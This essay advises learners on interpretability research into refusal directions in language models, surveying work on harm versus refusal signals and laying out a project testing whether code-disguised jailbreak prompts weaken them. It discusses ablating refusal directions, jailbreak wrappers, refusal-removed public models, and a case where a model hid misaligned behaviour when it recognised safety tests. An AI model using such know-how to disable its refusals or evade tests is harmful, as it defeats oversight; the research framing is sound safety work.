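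*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. In its middle layers, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the harm directions of several Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. A model can therefore detect harm about equally well in every language and still refuse at different rates. This may explain why an English direction transfers well to some languages while refusal rates in others stay low.

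The same result supports the separation between harm and refusal that Chua and colleagues found in five model families. Researchers disagree about how the two connect. Reblitz-Richardson compared four models and found that refusal depended mainly on the model's representation of harm in two of them, with causal evidence in only one. In the third, refusal drew on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

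On layers, Weng and colleagues also report that harmfulness is already readable in base models, while the MLPs in the chat versions write refusal more strongly and more selectively. The BlueDot participant's write-up, *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, concludes that refusal is redundant, but its experiment couldn't distinguish redundancy from carry-over between layers, and another sweep of the same kind couldn't either.

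Many researchers have studied over-refusal on prompts that merely sound dangerous, but far fewer have studied other kinds. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines whether the ordinary refusal direction predicts when a model declines to engage with a user who discloses suicidal thoughts. It measured activations in six models but intervened in only two. The topic matters for users, and a wrong intervention could do harm, so it suits a team with clinical advice better than a beginner working alone.

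The table gives the verdicts as of early December 2026.

| Question | Nearest work | Agreed | Disputed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one direction control refusal in another chat model? | Wang and colleagues on dimensionality, October 2026 | One direction can cause and suppress safety refusals | Little | Saturated |
| Are harmfulness and refusal separate? | Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026; Chua and colleagues, July 2026 | Their directions differ at some tokens and layers | How much refusal depends on represented harm | Crowded but disputed |
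| Do extra directions matter? | Wang and colleagues on dimensionality, October 2026; Winninger, July 2026 | Many directions can control refusal | Whether removing several beats the best single one | Crowded but disputed |
| Do suffixes and other jailbreak prompts suppress the direction? | Chua and colleagues, July 2026 | Many successful prompts weaken refusal near the end of the prompt | Whether perceived harm also falls, and what causes the drop | Saturated for the drop, disputed for its cause |
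| Which layers matter? | Weng and colleagues, October 2026; *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, August 2026 | Effective directions usually come from the middle layers | Whether refusal has true backups | Saturated for simple sweeps, disputed for backups |
| Does the result hold for new kinds of model? | Young, November 2026; *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, September 2026 | It holds for most open transformers | Whether newer releases resist removal | Saturated for ordinary chat models, disputed across releases |
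| Does it hold in other languages? | *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, August 2026; Wang and colleagues on languages, May 2025 | An English direction works in many languages | What happens where models rarely refuse | Saturated for major languages, disputed for low-resource ones |
| Can a direction detect harmful requests? | *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, September 2026 | Detection works on familiar prompts | Whether it works on unfamiliar prompts and on requests the model answers | Crowded but disputed |
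| Can steering reduce over-refusal? | Miao and colleagues, October 2026; *Risk and Refusal*, October 2026 | Several methods reduce it | Whether they beat weakening refusal in general | Disputed, with some kinds barely examined |

All of these topics have been studied at least in part, but narrower questions remain. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, for example, leaves open the question about encoded prompts. A gap in the literature is only a weak reason to start a project, since a question may be unanswered because nobody needs the answer or because no available experiment could provide it. If a question is disputed, at least some readers care about the result.

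### Nanda's view of the 2024 paper

Nanda later commented that the paper was one of the most influential he had supervised. It had inspired at least some research at all the leading AI companies, and for a time people often said it was why they took up interpretability. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had names referring to an adaptation of the technique, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each.

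Nanda hadn't expected any of this. Researchers in the field already thought that a single direction represents most concepts, so the finding didn't seem important. Nanda now thinks the application mattered more, because the paper showed that interpretability could easily do something striking and hard to fake. Nanda also misjudged the demand for models with refusal removed, assuming that anyone who wanted one would make it by fine-tuning. But Nanda believes that such models would have existed without the paper, and that its largest effect was on research.

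A novelty check can mislead if it covers only methods. The 2024 project would have seemed unoriginal by that standard, because directions and steering were already familiar, but it would have seemed more original to someone searching for its result, since nobody had shown such complete control of refusal across so many models. This is only one case, though, and people rarely write retrospectives about the many familiar methods that produced nothing useful when applied to a new behaviour.

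### When to start caring about novelty

Nanda's guide for newcomers, last updated in September 2025, seems to give conflicting advice. It recommends replicating and extending a paper, and the first paper it suggests is the 2024 refusal study. Later it tells readers to avoid fads and to check that nobody has already done their project. The two pieces of advice apply at different stages:

1. Spend at most a month on the basics.
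2. Do small projects of one to five days each for two to four weeks, without worrying about originality.
3. Move to sprints of one or two weeks, and drop each project at the end unless it is going very well.

Nanda deliberately puts the warning about fads after the second stage, because early projects are for learning. He also says in the guide that the refusal method is easy to apply to a new model, because the learner can reuse the data, but harder to apply to a new concept.

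Two of the fads it lists are relevant to extending the refusal work. One is finding a circuit by intervening on a model's components. Nanda thinks identifying a circuit is no longer enough, and a project must use the circuit to show something less obvious about the model. The other is incremental work on sparse autoencoders, including projects whose only motivation is to try them on another task. A learner who wants to search for refusal features should therefore have a question the features would help answer.

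*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's guide recommended in December 2025, explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that could help make advanced AI safe, and measures progress on a proxy task, a concrete test that stands in for the real goal. It tries simple methods first and limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks.

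Its main example uses a technique much like refusal steering. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, partly because it recognised they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

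By this standard, a disputed question about refusal may not be worth answering. The number of refusal directions would matter if it predicted which defences fail, but much less if it changed only how researchers describe the model. The team acknowledges that its approach rests on its goals and on wanting results within about ten years. Someone who wants to understand networks for their own sake can reasonably choose differently. Even then, the team recommends testing an explanation by its predictions. It cites the refusal direction as a good example because the 2024 claim implied that ablation would stop refusals.

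### The value of a saturated project

A saturated project is poor research but good practice because the learner already knows roughly what should happen. An unexpected result usually means there is a mistake in the prompt format, the intervention or the scoring. In a new project, the same mistake could pass for a discovery. The BlueDot participant's audit of refusal keywords, for example, came out of a routine replication.

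There is little direct evidence on how mentors rate such projects. Nanda says that hiring managers look for completed projects with public write-ups, and that a careful negative result is much better than a poorly supported positive one. Nanda also finds it flattering when someone asking for advice has already built on the mentor's work. These remarks favour a well-executed replication over an unfinished ambitious project, but they don't show how a replication compares with a modest original result.

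Mentors' projects suggest that they want to apply the same skills elsewhere. In SPAR's spring 2026 list, *Research Projects*, Arditi offered a project on training one model to find strange behaviour in another, possibly with a reward based on the second model's activations. Another mentor wanted to test whether models can hide their thoughts from classifiers that read activations. A learner who has measured and changed a refusal direction has practised much of what these projects need. But the list reflects mentors' research interests and doesn't show how they select applicants.

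Coding agents have probably made a routine replication less impressive. In September 2025, Nanda credited better language models with much of the marked improvement in mentees' work over six months, and wrote that simple interpretability agents had become possible. Google DeepMind's team counts investigations that agents can carry out among the field's successes. Nobody seems to have measured how coding agents affect mentors' judgements, but a working replication is weaker evidence of programming skill than it was in 2024.

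A saturated project can still show judgement, such as choosing a fair control, noticing a faulty score or deciding that a model is unsuitable. How much the learner gains depends on how much of the work they do. Nanda recommends using language models as tutors while learning, without copying their code, and rewriting key experiments by hand before publication if a model wrote most of the original code. A saturated project is a good place to practise this, because the learner can check both the model's code and their own rewrite against published results.

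A reasonable limit for the replication is the one to five days Nanda allows for a small project. The write-up should call the work a replication and report any faults it uncovered, since those may be the only findings new to other researchers.

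## A project plan worked through from question to write-up

Researchers still disagree about whether jailbreak prompts lower a model's harmfulness signal, its refusal signal or both. The example plan below turns that question into a project a learner could finish. Its thresholds are judgement calls, and any example numbers without a source are invented.

### Narrowing the question

Chowdhury and colleagues have largely answered the question for role-play, so another role-play study on the same models would add little. When a wrapper stopped three of their models from refusing HarmBench requests, the difference between harmful and harmless requests kept 79–85% of its size at the request but only 17–25% at the start of the reply.

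Chua and colleagues found that when harmful requests were disguised as code, the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B fell to about the level of ordinary harmless requests. However, they compared the code prompts only with plain requests, and harmless requests in code might score lower still. This leaves the narrower question of whether harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones along the harmfulness and refusal directions when all are in the same published code format.

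The answer matters for at least one defence. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful requests raise both signals together. On Llama, this training cut the success rate of one rewording attack from 47% to 6%, but the code attack's rate fell only from 35% to 29%. They think this is because the code prompts have near-zero components along both directions, so the training has little to strengthen. If harmful requests in code still stand out from harmless ones, including code examples when extracting the directions might help. If they don't, the model may first have to learn to recognise harm in code.

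### Four groups of prompts

JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Writing each request both in plain wording and in the code format gives four groups of 100. The harmful requests suit the project because Zhao and colleagues' models refused almost all of them in plain wording. HarmBench would be a worse choice. Llama refused only 54.2% of the plain HarmBench requests in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, and a request that the model already answers can't show a loss of refusal.

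Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are sensible models because both earlier studies used them, so the learner can check baselines against published figures.

Both directions should come from plain prompts that appear nowhere else in the project. Chowdhury and colleagues' supplement pairs 520 AdvBench requests with harmless counterparts, and 300 of these pairs are enough. The learner should remove two pairs with known faults, one whose "harmless" counterpart is still harmful and one whose counterpart is malformed, along with any request that overlaps with JailbreakBench. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* removed any test prompt that shared a run of eight tokens with its training data, and the same method works here.

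As in Zhao and colleagues' work, the harmfulness direction comes from the end of the user's message and the refusal direction from the prompt-end position. If either direction were computed partly from wrapped prompts, projections onto it would partly repeat the result the project is meant to measure.

### Why harmless requests need the wrapper too

Suppose that plain harmful requests average 6 along the harmfulness direction and plain harmless ones average 1. In code, the harmful requests average 2. It looks as though the model has almost stopped registering the harm, but this depends on the harmless requests in code:

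| Harmless requests in code | Gap in plain wording | Gap in code | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5 | 5 | The format lowers every score equally, and harm stands out as much as before |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | The format removes most of the difference |

Without the fourth group, the learner can't tell these cases apart. Similarly, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* trained its detector on both harmful and harmless prompts in jailbreak templates so that the detector would respond to the request and not to the template.

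The wrapper must also leave a harmless request harmless. In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues gave Llama harmless requests inside part of a role-play wrapper. The judge rated 31.4% of the replies as harmful assistance and 57.4% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The wrapper itself described an attack, so those prompts were a poor harmless group. The learner should choose a code format with no harmful aim of its own and check it by reading the replies to harmless requests.

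### One token position for all four groups

The last token of the user's message is part of the request in a plain prompt, but it may be a bracket or part of a comment in a code prompt. A difference between the two prompts could then reflect the token rather than the harm.

Reading activations at the request's own tokens doesn't solve this. A model processes text from left to right, so later text cannot change those activations. The representation of harm would seem well preserved there, however strongly the later text affected the reply. Also, a code format may not contain the request as one unbroken piece.

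A simple solution is to end every message in all four groups with the same neutral sentence, such as "Please respond to the message above." The last token is then always the same and comes after the whole message. The prompts used to extract the directions need the same ending, and the learner must check that it doesn't change how often the model refuses plain requests. The system message should also stay the same. In Chowdhury and colleagues' main comparison, it varied for Llama and Qwen.

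### What each account predicts

For each direction, the gap is the average projection of the harmful requests minus that of the harmless requests. The main result is the share of the gap that survives in code:

share kept = gap in code / gap in plain wording

The learner should decide in advance how to read this number. One reasonable rule is to call a gap mostly kept if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 0.5, mostly lost if the whole interval lies below 0.5, and unclear otherwise. Chowdhury and colleagues' figures of 79–85% and 17–25% are well above and well below 0.5, respectively.

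| Account | Harmfulness gap | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|
| The format lowers perceived harm, and refusal falls as a result | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |
| The format weakens refusal but not perceived harm | Mostly kept | Mostly lost |
| Neither account is right | Kept or lost | Mostly kept, although the model refuses less |

The last row needs one more condition. If the format lowers the refusal projection of harmful and harmless requests equally, the gap stays the same, but the harmful requests may no longer score high enough to cause a refusal. The second account could then still be right. The result refutes both accounts only if the harmful requests in code also stay closer to the plain harmful average than to the plain harmless one. This is a realistic possibility, since in Chua and colleagues' test of reworded requests on Llama, the refusal signal was active and the model still complied.

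Finding that both gaps are mostly lost, as in the first row, would not establish that one loss caused the other, because the format may have weakened each signal separately. To test for a causal link, a follow-up could restore the harmfulness component to its usual value and see whether refusals return.

### How many prompts are enough

The refusal rates come first, because the project only makes sense if the code format lowers them. For two groups of n separate prompts with refusal rates p and q, the 95% margin of error on the difference is approximately

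1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

Planning for rates near 50% is safest because chance variation is largest there. If the observed rates are 50% and 30%, a difference of 20 percentage points, the margin with 100 prompts per group is about 13 points, so the interval runs from about 7 to 33 and excludes zero. With 32 per group, the margin is about 23.5 points and the interval runs from −3.5 to 43.5, which is too wide to tell whether the format had any effect. A study with 100 prompts per group will detect a true difference of 20 points about 84% of the time, and one with 32 per group will detect it less than 40% of the time.

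This formula assumes separate prompts, but here each request appears in both conditions. Some requests are easier to refuse than others whatever the format, and comparing each request with itself removes much of that variation. The test that does this for yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test, which looks only at requests whose outcome changes. Suppose that among 100 requests, 25 change from refused to answered and 5 change the other way. The difference is again 20 points, but the margin is now

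1.96 × √(25 + 5 − (25 − 5)²/100) / 100

or about 10 points. If the format had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about 3 times in 10,000. With 32 requests and a similar split of 8 to 2, it would occur about 11% of the time. Pairing makes better use of the data, but it doesn't rescue a sample that is too small.

The projections also need margins of error. Each harmful request has a harmless partner on the same topic, so the learner can calculate how much the gap between their projections changes when both are written in code. If these changes have a standard deviation of 4 and the average gap in plain text is 5, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 with 100 pairs, or 16% of the gap. With 32 pairs it is about 28%. To get a 95% confidence interval for the share of the gap kept in code, the learner can draw 100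 pairs at random with replacement, keeping all four prompts of each pair together, and recalculate the share. After 2,000 repetitions, the interval is the middle 95% of the results.

Trying the same 100 requests in three code formats gives 300 code prompts, but the sample size is still 100 independent requests. The extra formats show whether the result depends on the format.

### Order of work and stopping points

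The project should start with Llama, and each stage should end with a decision:

| Stage | Working days | Continue only if | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | 3 | The model refuses at least 80% of held-out harmful requests, and ablation and addition each change refusal by at least 50 points | Fix the code or change the model |
| Controls | 2 | The two directions measure different things on plain prompts | Publish the replication and the failed check |
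| Pilot with 32 pairs | 1 | At least 5 refusals disappear in code, and at least 28 of the replies to harmless requests are harmless and coherent | Try one other published format, then stop |
| Full run | 2 | At least one of the two gaps is clearly kept or lost | Publish an inconclusive result |
| Second model | 2 | Qwen passes the same checks | Publish the Llama result alone |

The replication stage uses AdvBench pairs left over from the extraction. It should also check how well the harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests. Reblitz-Richardson, who also used matched pairs, reports a separation of about five standard deviations in GPT-OSS-20B.

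The controls stage includes the random directions and the audit of the judge, but its most important test is whether the project can distinguish the two accounts. If both directions measure the same mixture of harm and refusal, the two gaps will shrink together whatever effect the format has. Harmless questions that the model refuses can expose this problem, because they should score high along the refusal direction and low along the harmfulness direction. XSTest has 250 safe questions, and Chua and colleagues found that Llama refused 10.9% of the ones they tested and Qwen 9.1%, so each model should provide about 25, which is enough for a rough check.

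XSTest also shows whether the harmfulness direction works on unfamiliar wording. Kwon trained a harm classifier on AdvBench that gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.97 but XSTest's unsafe questions only 0.49. Training it on more varied harmful prompts made it more sensitive but also raised the share of safe questions it wrongly flagged from 12% to 64%, so adding data until the direction passes is not a safe fix.

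The pilot uses 32 more of the leftover AdvBench pairs. It is meant to catch practical problems, such as a model that explains the code instead of answering the request, and is too small to test either account. It also gives a first estimate of how much the projections vary, which shows whether 100 pairs will be enough.

Before the full run, the learner should fix the layer, the judge's instructions, the exclusion rules and the prediction table. The layer should be the one that works best on plain prompts, because choosing it after seeing the code prompts would favour one of the accounts. The learner should also leave the JailbreakBench requests unused until the full run. Chowdhury and colleagues disclose that 230 of the 258 request pairs in their final test had already appeared in earlier analyses, so they don't present the test as fully independent.

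The main analysis should include every request. A second analysis can separate the requests the model still refuses in code from those it now answers, but one of these groups may be tiny. With one role-play wrapper, Llama still refused only 4 of 457 AdvBench requests. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated their comparison with minimum group sizes of 5, 10 and 20. A minimum of 20 would be sensible here.

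The Qwen experiment is a valid test only if the learner changes nothing except what the model requires, such as the chat template and the layer, which should be chosen by the same rule as for the first model. If the results differ between the two models, that difference is the finding, and averaging the results would hide it.

### Compute and time

Zhao and colleagues ran models of this size on graphics cards with 40 GB of memory. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 GB, which leaves room for the activations. Leung's 8 GB card was enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A learner without a larger card could therefore run a smaller model, but could not compare its results directly with the earlier ones.

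The full run is small. With 400 prompts and replies of up to 256 tokens, the model generates at most 102,400 tokens, which takes about 34 minutes even at a slow 50 tokens per second. Saved activations from all 32 layers of Llama at two positions use about half a megabyte of storage per prompt.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* sampled 20 replies to each prompt, which gives a refusal rate for each prompt instead of a single yes or no. Doing that here would take up to 11 hours per model at the same speed. It is worth doing if many requests are borderline, but it isn't a substitute for more requests.

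The table's ten working days are an estimate for someone who already has a working replication script, and the write-up will take several more days. Lee, Breck and Arditi began their search for features upstream of refusal in the same amount of time, two weeks. Most of the time will be spent finding mistakes and reading the model's replies rather than running it.

### What the write-up must contain

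The write-up should open with the question, the result and the models tested. It then needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the work without seeing any harmful replies:

- the exact model versions, chat templates, system message and closing sentence;
- the public identifier of every prompt, and the reason for each exclusion;
- the token positions, the layer and the rule for choosing it;
- the predictions and thresholds, with the date on which the learner fixed them;
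- the average projection of all four groups along both directions, with the shares kept and their confidence intervals;
- the same projections at every layer, labelled as exploratory;
- the number of requests that changed from refused to answered and from answered to refused;
- the results of the controls and the judge audit;
- every setting that failed, including code formats and models that the learner dropped.

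The list of failures matters because without it a reader can't tell whether a result came from the first code format or the sixth. Null results belong near the top if they limit the main claim. For example, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports in its abstract that its defence only matches a trivial rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires.

An unclear result is not evidence of no change. If an estimated 0.7 of the harmfulness gap remains, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.0, the format may have removed more than half of the gap or none of it. In the write-up, you should report that the sample was too small to decide. If the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.1, you can report that most of the gap remained.

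Reporting how many wrong labels would erase the result is also useful. In the example with 25 changes in one direction and 5 in the other, changing 20 labels would be enough. Chowdhury and colleagues found that at least 145 of their 516 labels would have to be wrong to erase their largest effect, but only 3 to erase one of their smallest.

The claims should cover only the models and the format tested. Even a second version of Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained with a different random seed, might respond differently to the same code format. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares models from the public DataDecide collection that differed only in their pretraining seed and then received the same safety training. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the safety training's seed differed.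 The paper covers which prompts work, not what those prompts do to activations.

If the second account's predictions held in both models, the write-up could conclude that, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, this code format removed most of the refusal gap but left most of the harmfulness gap. One hundred pairs of requests in one format would be far too little evidence for the broader claim that jailbreaks leave perceived harm intact.
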